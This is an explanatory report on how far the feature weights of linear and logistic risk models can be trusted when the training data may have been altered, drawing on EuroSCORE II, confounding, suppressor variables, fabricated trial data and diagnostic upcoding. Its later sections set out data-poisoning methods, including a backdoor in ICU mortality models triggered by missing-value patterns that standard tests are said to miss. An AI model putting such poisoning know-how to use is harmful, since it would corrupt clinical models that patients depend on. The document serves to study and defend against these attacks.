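# Whether Feature Weights Can Be Trusted When the Training Data May Have Been Altered

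## What a table of feature weights is and how experts read it

A feature weight, or coefficient, is the number by which a linear model multiplies one of its inputs when it makes a prediction. A surgical risk calculator, for instance, multiplies the patient's age by one weight and a yes/no entry for diabetes by another, adds up the products and converts the total into a chance of death. Such models are mainly used for prediction, but doctors, epidemiologists and economists also print the weights in a table and read them as evidence of which factors raise the risk, which lower it, and which matter most. *Are logistic models really interpretable* describes logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, as one of the prototypical interpretable models, and counts sharing coefficients as a form of transparency.

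The software computes the weights from data, though, and someone with access to the records can change an outcome, add patients who never existed or edit a measurement. The software will still produce a table, and someone reading it won't see the alterations. Even if the model still predicts well, its weights may be wrong.

### How a model gets its weights

The training data have one row per record, usually a patient. The features are the recorded inputs, such as age or blood pressure. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as death within 30 days, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Linear regression predicts the label with a weighted sum:

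prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the patient's features and b₁ to bₚ are the weights. The intercept, b₀, is the prediction for a patient whose features are all zero.

Fitting means choosing the b's, usually by least squares, which finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between each patient's label and the prediction. This calculation uses the labels as given and does not test whether they are true. With a single yes/no feature, the best prediction for each group is the group's average label, so b₀ is the average among patients without the factor, and b₁ is the average among patients with it minus b₀. With many features, software solves one equation per weight, all together, and each weight is the change in the prediction per unit of its feature when the other features stay the same.

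A straight line suits a yes/no label poorly because it can run below 0 and above 1. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* illustrates another weakness with simulated tumour data. Two extra data points shift the line so far that 0.5 no longer works as a cut-off between the classes, while a logistic curve barely moves. This illustration is weak evidence about the effect of two points chosen by an attacker. Researchers still use linear regression on yes/no labels because its weights can be read directly as differences in risk.

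Logistic regression passes the same weighted sum through a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ)))

Rearranging gives a form that is easier to interpret:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

The quantity P / (1 − P) is the odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. One more unit of x₁ adds b₁ to the logarithm of the odds, and so multiplies the odds by exp(b₁), which is called the odds ratio. A weight of 0 gives an odds ratio of 1, meaning the odds do not change.

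The software fits the weights by maximum likelihood. For any candidate set of weights, the model assigns a probability to the label recorded for each patient. The software multiplies these probabilities, adjusts the weights, and repeats until the product stops growing. The method fails if one feature perfectly separates the two outcomes, because the product keeps growing as that feature's weight increases without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

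### A published table: EuroSCORE II

Cardiac surgeons around the world use a logistic model called EuroSCORE II to estimate a patient's chance of dying in hospital after a heart operation. Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) collected data on 22,381 patients from 154 hospitals in 43 countries over twelve weeks of 2010. They fitted the model on about three quarters of the patients, tested it on the rest, and published every weight in *EuroSCORE II*. Six of the weights appear below, and the odds ratios are their exponentials.

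| Risk factor | Weight | Odds ratio | z | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous cardiac surgery | 1.119 | 3.06 | 9.12 | <0.001 |
| Critical state before the operation | 1.087 | 2.96 | 7.36 | <0.001 |
| Insulin-dependent diabetes | 0.354 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 0.015 |
| Female sex | 0.220 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 0.021 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.189 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 0.126 |
| Age, per year over 60 | 0.029 | 1.03 | 4.32 | <0.001 |

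The last two columns concern chance. Each weight has a standard error, which estimates how much the weight would typically vary across samples of patients from the same population. Dividing the weight by its standard error gives z. P is the probability of getting a z at least this far from zero if the true weight were zero. By convention, researchers call a weight statistically significant when P is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. These calculations account for chance differences between samples, but they assume the patient records are correct.

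*Web-Based Platform for the Chilean Cardiac Surgery Registry* describes a system with a EuroSCORE II screen that shows clinicians how much each factor adds to the patient's total. The weights depend on the dataset used to fit them and can be revised. The review *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* describes how the original 1999 EuroSCORE lost accuracy until its developers reassessed the predictors and adjusted their weights. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2026) refits EuroSCORE II to nationwide registry data for a later endpoint and a single type of operation, and reports better predictions than the unmodified model on 16,374 Swedish procedures.

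### Four ways to read a weight

A reading is a conclusion that an expert draws from a weight. The simplest reading is based on the weight's sign. For example, previous heart surgery has a positive weight, so the surgeon concludes that it goes with higher risk.

The size of a weight is harder to interpret. In a linear regression on deaths, a weight of 0.04 means four percentage points more risk for every patient. In a logistic model, the change in risk depends on the patient's starting risk. For example, EuroSCORE II predicts a 0.5% risk of death for a 60-year-old man who needs a planned coronary bypass and has none of the model's risk factors. Previous heart surgery triples the odds of death, which would raise his risk to 1.5%. If other problems had already raised his risk to 20%, the same weight would raise it to 43%.

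Experts also rank features by their weights, but the ranking can mislead if they ignore the units. The weight for diabetes is twelve times the weight for age, but diabetes can only go from 0 to 1, while age is in years. An 80-year-old is 20 units above a 60-year-old, which adds 0.57 to the log odds and gives an odds ratio of 1.77, well above that of diabetes. If Nashef and colleagues had recorded age in decades, its weight would be ten times larger and every prediction would be the same. Previous surgery still ranks first among these six features, because matching its weight would take 39 years of age, and the oldest patient in the data was 95.

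The usual remedy is standardisation, in which the analyst subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. This makes the sizes and ranks of the weights comparable, although the scale now depends on who happens to be in the data. Another remedy is to vary each feature across its realistic range and see how the predicted risk changes. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, which covers the American Heart Association's equations for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The basic version has 19 coefficients, including terms that let a risk factor's effect change with age, and the researchers warn that the resulting estimates may not be intuitive for clinicians or patients. For an otherwise average woman of 50, varying kidney function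 moved the predicted risk between 1.7% and 13.8%, blood pressure between 1.4% and 8.2%, and total cholesterol only between 1.6% and 2.2%. These differences can affect treatment, since US blood-pressure guidelines recommend that doctors consider a 7.5% risk threshold when deciding on medication.

The fourth thing readers look at is whether a feature is in the table at all. Some fitting methods, such as the lasso, penalise large weights and set many of them to exactly zero. Others add features one at a time and stop when the fit no longer improves enough. EuroSCORE II shows that a feature's presence or absence does not prove whether it matters, though readers tend to treat it as proof. Its developers made some features compulsory, so chronic lung disease is in the table although it was not statistically significant. They left out a blood marker of heart strain, despite earlier evidence that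 it predicts outcomes, because only 7.3% of patients had a recorded value. Serum albumin, their chosen measure of liver function, showed practically no relationship with risk, and they suspected that hospitals had used different units and laboratory methods.

### Two studies with the same weight

The rest of this report uses two invented studies as test cases. Both test whether a risk factor is associated with death within 30 days. Each has one feature, which is 1 for patients with the factor and 0 for those without it.

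| | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, with the factor | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Study A, without it | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Study B, with the factor | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Study B, without it | 3,600 | 288 | 8% |

The least-squares weight is the difference between the group averages, which is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 in both studies. The logistic weight is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is the odds with the factor divided by the odds without it. In Study A these odds are 60/440 and 40/460, so the ratio is 1.57. In Study B they are 48/352 and 288/3,312, and the ratio is also 1.57. The logistic weight is therefore 0.45 in both studies.

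Both weights are statistically significant. The standard error of the 0.04 weight is about 0.019 in Study A (z of about 2.1) and about 0.017 in Study B (z of about 2.4). Standard regression output gives a z of 2.7 for Study B because it assumes the same spread in both groups, while the 2.4 is calculated with a separate spread for each. Study B has four times as many patients, but its standard error is only slightly smaller because just 400 of them have the factor.

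An expert comparing the two tables would conclude from both that the factor raises the odds of death by a little over half and that chance is an unlikely explanation. If anything, Study B looks more reliable because it has a larger sample and a higher z. Standardising would separate the logistic weights somewhat, to 0.22 in Study A and 0.13 in Study B, because the factor is rarer in Study B and the feature's standard deviation is therefore 0.3 there, compared with 0.5 in Study A. Tampering will affect the two studies differently.

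### Right predictions and right weights

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to produce the model an attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generates signatures for computer worms. It also lists later attacks on linear regression and on tabular data in healthcare and finance. One simple method, the label flip, changes a recorded yes to a no, or the reverse, without changing the features. Builders of medical models have also considered dishonest records. Nashef and colleagues include "resistance to falsification" among four criteria for choosing a model's risk factors.

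Security researchers mostly measure the damage by wrong predictions. In NIST's classification, availability attacks make a model perform worse overall, while targeted and backdoor attacks make it wrong on chosen cases. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) is typical. Its attacker can change fewer than half of the labels and aims to lower the trained model's accuracy on test data. NIST notes that availability attacks are usually detectable because they cause a large drop in standard performance measures.

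Tampering can reverse the sign of a weight without greatly reducing the model's measured performance. Suppose somebody alters Study A until the fitted weight is −0.04, so that the model gives a risk of 8% to patients with the factor and 12% to those without. If the model predicts death only when the risk passes 50%, it predicts survival for everyone and is right for 90% of the true records, exactly as before. On the same records, the average squared error of its risk estimates rises from 0.0896 to 0.0912, or by less than 2%. But a doctor who relied on the weight would mistake a risk factor for a protective one. One common measure would reveal the change. The chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, counting ties as half, falls from 0.56 to 0.44. The fall is this large because the model has only one feature, and it could be far smaller if a dozen other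 features largely determined the ranking. These comparisons also assume that the test records are clean. If they come from the same altered source, the false weight can score better than the true one.

Even unaltered data may not determine a single table of weights. While building EuroSCORE II, Nashef and colleagues found several models that fitted the data and "gave similar prediction". Predictive accuracy was not enough to choose among them, so they relied partly on clinical face validity, meaning agreement with what heart surgeons already believed.

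## What a weight can mean when the data are honest

Tampering matters only to an interpretation of a weight that unaltered data could have supported. Even if every record behind EuroSCORE II is true, for example, a surgeon cannot safely conclude from its table that preventing diabetes would lower a patient's risk by exactly the amount listed. So the first step in checking a table of weights is to work out what they could mean if the data were unaltered.

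At a minimum, a weight describes an association. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) explains that the coefficient shows how a feature is associated with the outcome, given the other features in the model. Reading it as a causal effect requires further assumptions, and the table of coefficients does not show whether they hold.

### Confounding and the Table 2 fallacy

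In Study A, the factor had a weight of 0.04, or four percentage points more risk of death. Suppose the hospitals had also recorded whether each patient was over 75:

| | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the factor, over 75 | 300 | 48 | 16% |
| With the factor, 75 or under | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Without it, over 75 | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Without it, 75 or under | 400 | 24 | 6% |

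Within each age group, the factor makes no difference to the death rate. Patients with the factor die more often only because more of them are old, so removing the factor would not prevent any deaths. Age is a confounder, meaning it influences both the factor and the outcome. A regression on both features gives the factor a weight of 0 and age a weight of 0.10.

If the second feature is instead kidney damage, and the factor causes it, the regression still gives 0 and 0.10 with the same numbers. But removing the factor would now save lives by preventing kidney damage, and the original 0.04 is the right estimate of its effect. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires knowing that a risk factor can damage kidneys but cannot make people older.

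Published tables make this step easy to skip. In a typical epidemiology paper, the first table describes the patients and the second lists the adjusted weights or odds ratios for every feature in the model. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading all those rows as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age, both of which also affect the chance of infection. The weight for HIV estimates the whole effect of infection, but the weight for smoking estimates only part of smoking's effect, because the model compares people with the same HIV status and so leaves out any harm that smoking does through HIV. The weight for age leaves out even more, since age also affects smoking.

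An unrecorded cause of both smoking and stroke makes things worse. The HIV weight is still sound, because adjusting for smoking blocks the link between HIV and the unrecorded cause. But the smoking weight absorbs some of that cause's effect. The age weight is also wrong because, among people who smoke equally, the old and the young will differ in the unrecorded cause, even though it is unrelated to age in the population as a whole. The standard errors in the table don't show that only the HIV weight can be trusted.

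A feature's weight can depend on which other features the model includes, but the size of the effect varies. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* examines 2,963,888 births in California, with preeclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) as the main factor and preterm birth as the outcome. The estimate for a previous preterm birth rose by 10% when the researchers fitted a model suited to its total effect. The estimate for alcohol abuse fell by 23% once they adjusted for drug abuse, and the estimate for education hardly changed. A weight's sign can also change. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, whose weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

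Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the main factor's coefficient, or fitting a separate model for each factor of interest. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, treats the coefficients of adjustment variables as not worth reporting. This advice doesn't suit a prediction model like EuroSCORE II, which has no main factor. Its developers chose the features to predict deaths, so a causal reading of any of its coefficients is doubtful.

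### Large weights on features unrelated to the outcome

A feature can get a large weight without having any association with the outcome. Imagine a blood marker that measures 10 in healthy women and 12 in healthy men, and a disease that raises it by 1 in both. Men and women fall ill equally often. The marker alone is a poor guide, because a healthy man has a higher value than a sick woman. A linear model does better by subtracting the difference between the sexes:

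disease = marker − 10 − 2 × male

This formula gives the right answer for every patient, but it gives sex a weight of −2, twice as large as the marker's. A reader might conclude that being male protects against the disease, but sex alone does not predict who is ill. Standardising the features helps little. If half the patients are men and half are ill, the standardised weights are −1.00 for sex and 1.12 for the marker.

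Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress irrelevant variation in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a sex-specific baseline like this one to argue against the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

The problem is well known in brain imaging, where researchers often map a classifier's weights onto the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first had a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition. The second had a correlation of 0.04 and contained only noise, which was related to the noise in the first. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.92, but this required the classifier to give the noise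 channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could cut in the wrong place.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule for two features. The suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, s₁ is the standard deviation of the informative feature's noise, and s₂ is that of the suppressor's noise. In the brain-imaging case, c is about −0.77 and s₁ is 2.6 times s₂, which gives the factor of two. More data does not remove this weight, because the best possible model requires it.

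More elaborate importance scores don't solve the problem either. Wilming and colleagues worked out the importance that popular explanation methods would assign to the same two features, and most of the methods assigned some to the suppressor. One of these was permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions get when a feature's values are shuffled, and shuffling a suppressor does make them worse.

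Haufe and colleagues propose calculating the covariance between each feature and the model's output, and interpreting that instead of the weight. In the blood-marker example, the covariance for sex is zero. They tested this method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The raw logistic weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, while the covariances reached 0.96 or more.

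A zero association with the outcome does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, however. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* reworks a classic example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. More of the treated patients belong to the sex with the higher death rate. Once the regression includes sex, the treatment's weight becomes negative, corresponding to a risk of death about four percentage points lower, which may well be a real benefit. A feature with zero association and a nonzero weight could therefore be a suppressor or a cause whose effect was masked, and a table of weights may not show which.

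### Different weights, nearly the same predictions

Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. Suppose that a label depends on one feature, x₁, with a weight of 0.5, plus noise. A second feature, x₂, plays no part but has a correlation of ρ with x₁. The label and both features are standardised, so each has a variance of 1. Now move the whole 0.5 from x₁ to x₂. Every prediction changes by 0.5 × (x₂ − x₁), and the variance of x₂ − x₁ is 1 + 1 − 2ρ. The variance of the change is therefore

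0.5² × 2 × (1 − ρ)

For a correlation of 0.95 this is 0.025. With the right weights the average squared error is 0.75, because x₁ explains 0.25 of the label's variance. The wrong weights add the variance of the change to it:

| Correlation between the features | Variance of the change in predictions | Average squared error with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
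| 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.755 |

A model that ignored the features and always predicted the average would have an error of 1. When the features are uncorrelated, the wrong weights have an error above 1, which any test would reveal. At a correlation of 0.95, the error rises by only about 3%, even though the feature that matters has a weight of zero and the irrelevant one has all the weight. On 1,000 test patients, the standard error of the average squared error would be roughly 0.03, so a result of 0.775 would not look suspicious. An analyst with both sets of weights could compare them patient by patient and would probably find the better one. Someone with only one set cannot make this comparison, so a good test score does not show that the weights are right.

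The wrong model predicts well only while the two features stay correlated, so a test could expose it by using data from a hospital where they are not correlated. Its error there would rise towards the figure in the top row of the table. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not expose it, because the features would still be correlated.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) describes the set of linear regressions whose error stays within a chosen limit as an ellipsoid centred on the least-squares weights. With two features it is an ellipse, and at a correlation of 0.95 it is about six times longer in the direction that trades one weight for the other than in the direction that raises both. The sum of the two weights is therefore much better determined than either one. In the example, deleting the 0.5 would reduce accuracy ten times as much as moving it to the other feature.

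The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that are about equally good. He used the effect to argue that a well-fitting model may not reveal how the data arose (Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). EuroSCORE II's developers encountered it too. Some methods now look for such alternatives deliberately. *FasterRisk* (2022), which builds simple medical-style scores, swaps one feature at a time for another and keeps the versions that still fit well enough.

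In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that strong correlations between features make the weights fluctuate from one sample to the next and can give physically similar features large weights of opposite sign. Their datasets included 21,263 superconducting materials described by 81 overlapping features. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) mentions an extreme case from a simulation, in which two nearly identical and unimportant features received weights of 0.36 and −0.36. The two features' contributions almost cancel in every prediction, but someone reading the weights would take one feature to be harmful and the other protective.

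When the data are honest, standard errors give a careful reader some warning that weights are poorly determined. A correlation of 0.95 between two features makes the standard error of each weight about 3.2 times larger than it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

Correlation between features affects rankings most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay stable under retraining and put every feature in order. It also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Those rankings come from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, so the figure does not apply directly to printed weights. The paper instead proposes averaging over many models and reporting ties between interchangeable features, which is sensible for a table of weights too.

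### What ridge and lasso penalties do

Because the data constrain the weights so weakly, analysts often add a penalty that favours small ones. Ridge regression minimises half the average squared error plus α/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where the analyst chooses α. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the least-squares weights are 0.5 and 0. A mild ridge penalty (α = 0.05) changes them to 0.37 and 0.12. The predictions barely change (the variance of the difference is less than 0.002), but the irrelevant feature now has a weight about a third as large as the relevant feature's.

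The lasso penalises absolute values instead, and tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other. Suppose the two features have correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the label in one sample. Least squares gives them weights of 0.45 and 0.05. A lasso with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights gives 0.40 and exactly 0. If the two correlations were swapped, the first feature would get the weight of 0 instead. With a few hundred patients, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.02. *A Kernel of Truth* (2020), a study of how true and false rumours spread on Twitter, found that different random splits of the data produced lasso models with similar accuracy but very different features.

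Penalties still help somewhat. Sharma and colleagues found that ridge reduces large swings in the weights, though the weights can keep changing with α even when accuracy hardly changes. Analysts usually choose α for accuracy, and that value may not be the best one for interpreting the weights. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between the weights and the true pattern rose from 0.44 with no penalty to 0.65 with the lasso and 0.76 with ridge, but both penalised models still gave large weights to channels with no signal.

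### What the model computes and what drives the outcome

Linear models have a strong defence against much of the criticism of model explanations, because their weights are the numbers they actually use to calculate their output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using a model too complicated or secret to inspect and explaining it with a second model that approximates it. The second model must be wrong somewhere, or it could replace the first.

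Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that they depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that nobody outside the company can check. If the weights were published, there would be no dispute about whether COMPAS uses race. A judge could also see that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

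Readable models can also help people find bad data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led to larger gains, partly because the team could correct problems in the dataset. Doctors noticed something wrong with a pneumonia model that had learned asthma lowers the risk of death.

A weight is still not a fact about the world, and Rudin does not say it is. She distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and her 2025 essay recommends other methods, including causal inference, for learning how the data arose. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the blood-marker example, the formula contains sex, yet its output is unrelated to sex. An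 auditor looking for discrimination might demand that the developers remove the feature, which would make the predictions depend on sex. This is a good objection, but the weight still supports the narrower claim that the output changes by 2 if the entry for sex changes and the marker stays the same.

Tampering cannot make that narrower claim false. In the altered version of Study A, the model does subtract four percentage points for patients with the factor, and the table reports this correctly. But the claim that real patients with the factor die less often becomes false. Rudin's best argument for linear models gives no protection against tampering, because a model fitted to false records shows its weights as accurately as one fitted to true records.

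## Working out who could have altered the data, and how

A reader who doubts a table of weights has to examine the people and systems that handled the records. An assumption about tampering can be checked only if it states which changes a person could make, how many records they could change, whether they chose those records, and what they knew at the time. An analyst can then calculate whether that person could have produced the weight in question, and look for evidence that the assumption is wrong.

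### Four powers

The first power is flipping labels, which would leave Study A with the same 500 patients in each group. The second is adding invented or copied patients while leaving the genuine records unchanged. The third is editing feature values, which could move a patient who died from the group with the factor to the group without it. The fourth is removing records, which can mislead through selection even though every remaining record is true.

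Each kind of alteration can be checked against a different source. The admissions list can expose added or missing patients, a death register can expose flipped labels, and the original charts can expose edited values. These checks work only if the person who altered the data did not also control the source used for comparison.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) describes all of these powers with a single cost function. Every possible change to a record has a cost, which is infinite if the attacker cannot make that change, and the average cost over all records must not exceed 1. To let an attacker flip 2% of the labels in Study A, the analyst sets the cost of a flip at 1/0.02 = 50 and the cost of any other change at infinity. Twenty flips have a total cost of 1,000, which is exactly 1 per patient, so a twenty-first would exceed the limit.

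Authors count added records differently. The poisoning fraction is the number of added records divided by the number of clean records, so adding 250 patients to Study A would give 25%. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) divides by the size of the final dataset instead, which would give 20%.

### Who picks the records

Theorists have standard names for the main ways data can be altered. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines random classification noise as flipping each label with the same fixed probability. In malicious noise, an attacker can replace randomly selected records with anything. In nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole dataset first and chooses which records to replace, up to a limit. Statisticians call this strong contamination. They also use a weaker model, due to Huber, in which the attacker can only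 add points (*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, 2024).

| Route | Power | Who or what picks the records | Closest standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome coder who makes slips | Flip labels | Chance | Random classification noise |
| Dishonest outcome coder | Flip labels | The coder | Nasty noise limited to labels |
| Hospital that falsifies its own patients' records | Replace whole records | Chance, if patients reach hospitals at random | Malicious noise |
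| Hospital that invents patients | Add records | The hospital | Huber's model |
| Vendor that supplies the full data feed | All four | The vendor | Nasty noise, or strong contamination |
| Analyst who exports a selection | Remove records | The analyst | Subtractive contamination |

The matches are approximate. Honest coders make more mistakes on difficult cases, and a hospital that specialises in frail patients has access to an unusual part of the data.

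How far someone can shift a factor's weight depends heavily on whether they can choose which records to alter. Suppose someone can change 20 labels in Study A and wants to lower the factor's weight. It helps to change deaths to survivals among patients with the factor, and survivals to deaths among those without it. If the 20 records are picked at random, about one will be a death with the factor and nine will be survivals without it, so only about half the records are useful. Changing those would also raise the total number of deaths from 100 to about 108, which somebody might notice. A coder who picks the records can use all 20, and can keep the total at 100 by changing ten of each kind.

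In theory, how much an attacker gains by choosing which records to alter depends on the learning method. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, for efficient methods that must work on any population, nasty noise, where the attacker chooses the records, is essentially no harder to handle than malicious noise, where the records are chosen at random. For methods designed around one known distribution of features, they prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Both results concern the accuracy of predictions, so neither limits the damage to a weight. It is safer to assume that the attacker chose the records unless the route used to alter the data rules that out.

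In theory, label changes are also easier to tolerate than changes to whole records. Diochnos shows that no method can guarantee an error rate below 5% on every population if malicious noise reaches about 4.8% of records. If the attacker can change only labels, and only on randomly chosen records, a method with enough data can tolerate noise rates close to 50%. But this assumes that an exact rule produced all the unaltered labels, and deaths after surgery follow no such rule.

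The last part of the assumption is what whoever alters the data knows. An outcome coder probably sees both the factor and the outcome, while a hospital that invents patients may know nothing about the other hospitals' records. Keeping the data secret helps less than one might expect, because an analyst with a much larger sample can get similar protection by fitting on a random part of it, as Blanc and Valiant prove.

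### Fabricated patients in clinical trials

The clearest evidence of altered health data comes from clinical trials. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle, an editor at the journal, examined 526 trials submitted to it over about three years and found false data in 73 of them (14%). The rate was 44% among the 153 trials submitted with a spreadsheet of individual patient data and 2% among the 373 without one. Carlisle checked the spreadsheets for duplicated rows, repeated runs of numbers and impossible values. One spreadsheet had 536 rows, and its copied segments became apparent only after Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight. In another trial, a medical student had made the data up, according to the authors.

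The journal at first asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, and later asked for them routinely from seven countries, so the 44% is not an estimate for medical research as a whole. One editor made the judgements, and "false" covered copied figures and wrong calculations as well as invented patients. Still, the gap between 44% and 2% is a warning to anyone who has only a table of weights, which is also a summary. Most of the trials with false data had baseline averages that looked unremarkable.

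Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, studied 209 trials submitted to the same journal and classed 35 (17%) as bad enough to retract. All 35 had individual patient data available, and all came from single centres, where a small team might control every record. These trials overlap with Carlisle's and rely on the same original investigations, so they are not independent confirmation. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that Alfirevic and colleagues screened 374 trials in 18 systematic reviews and judged that 95 (25%) should be excluded as untrustworthy, though failing such a screen does not prove fabrication.

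Some of these trials have affected medical conclusions. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* recounts that several reviews found that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19, but included trials that appear to be partly or wholly fabricated. The spreadsheet for one trial contained repeating blocks of data. Without the suspect trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit. Carlisle describes a case that resembles the vendor route, in which two COVID-19 papers used data from the company Surgisphere. Their authors retracted them because all but one of the authors could not access the patient records. This case shows that researchers published results from data they could not check, but it does not prove what anyone did to the data.

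### Diagnoses that follow the money

People with no interest in research can also change health records. US Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays more for patients with certain diagnoses. In *Too Sick to be True?*, Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when Medicare announced that it would pay this way for stays in skilled nursing facilities, which care for patients after a hospital stay. They used 4.8 million stays and compared each facility's claim with the hospital's claim for the same patient, who had usually moved within about two days. After the announcement, facilities recorded 7.1% more diagnoses relative to the hospitals. The chance of a recorded obesity diagnosis rose by 7.3 percentage points, and of a recorded weight loss diagnosis by 9.8 points. The number of diagnoses rose more at for-profit facilities.

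Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme have a similar incentive. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about $40 billion a year in resulting overpayments. In Los Angeles County, the share of members recorded as having diabetes with complications ranged from 13.0% to 18.0% between insurance contracts, after adjustment for earlier health. Contracts that recorded diagnoses most intensively also provided fewer of the treatments that normally accompany those diagnoses. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* describes the same response to payment rules among hospitals and groups of care providers.

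This is good evidence that money changes what people record, but it does not show how much of the change is false. Both research teams acknowledge that a facility may have started to record real conditions it used to leave out. Even honest changes are a problem for someone interpreting a weight, because diagnoses are usually features and the changes alter their values. The changes depend on the date, the payer and the type of facility, so random noise describes them poorly, even though nobody was trying to attack a model. A weight for obesity fitted on records from before and after the rule mixes two meanings of "obese".

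### A trigger made of missing values

Deliberate attacks on medical models are much better documented in the laboratory. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Each patient's data formed a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, such as blood pressure. Staff do not measure everything every hour, so more than half of the cells are typically empty, and software fills them with the previous value or a default. The models also received a second grid, called a mask, showing whether each of the 816 values was measured or filled in.

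The researchers used the mask to plant a trigger. They generated a realistic pattern of missing values, imposed it on a small share of the training records by deleting or filling in cells, and reversed those records' labels. The models learned to connect the pattern with the false label. To exploit this, an attacker would have to impose the same pattern on a new patient's record. They would therefore need access to records both before and after training.

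The most relevant of the four models here is the simplest, which Joe and colleagues label LR and call linear regression, although the outcome is yes or no. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, it gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98% of the records that carried the trigger. An earlier attack that altered the measured values themselves needed 3%. With 2% poisoned, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out the patients who die, fell by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger. On ordinary records it fell by about 0.01 on average across the models, so a standard test would probably miss the attack.

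Joe and colleagues measured the attack's effect on predictions, but such an attack might change any single weight very little. Suppose the trigger differs from a patient's usual pattern in 400 of the 816 cells, and each difference adds 0.02 to the log odds in a logistic model. Together they add 8, which raises a 10% risk of death to 99.7%. Yet each weight gives an odds ratio of only 1.02, which a reader would overlook. The attack depends on the mask, however, so an attacker could do little with it against a model that does not use one.

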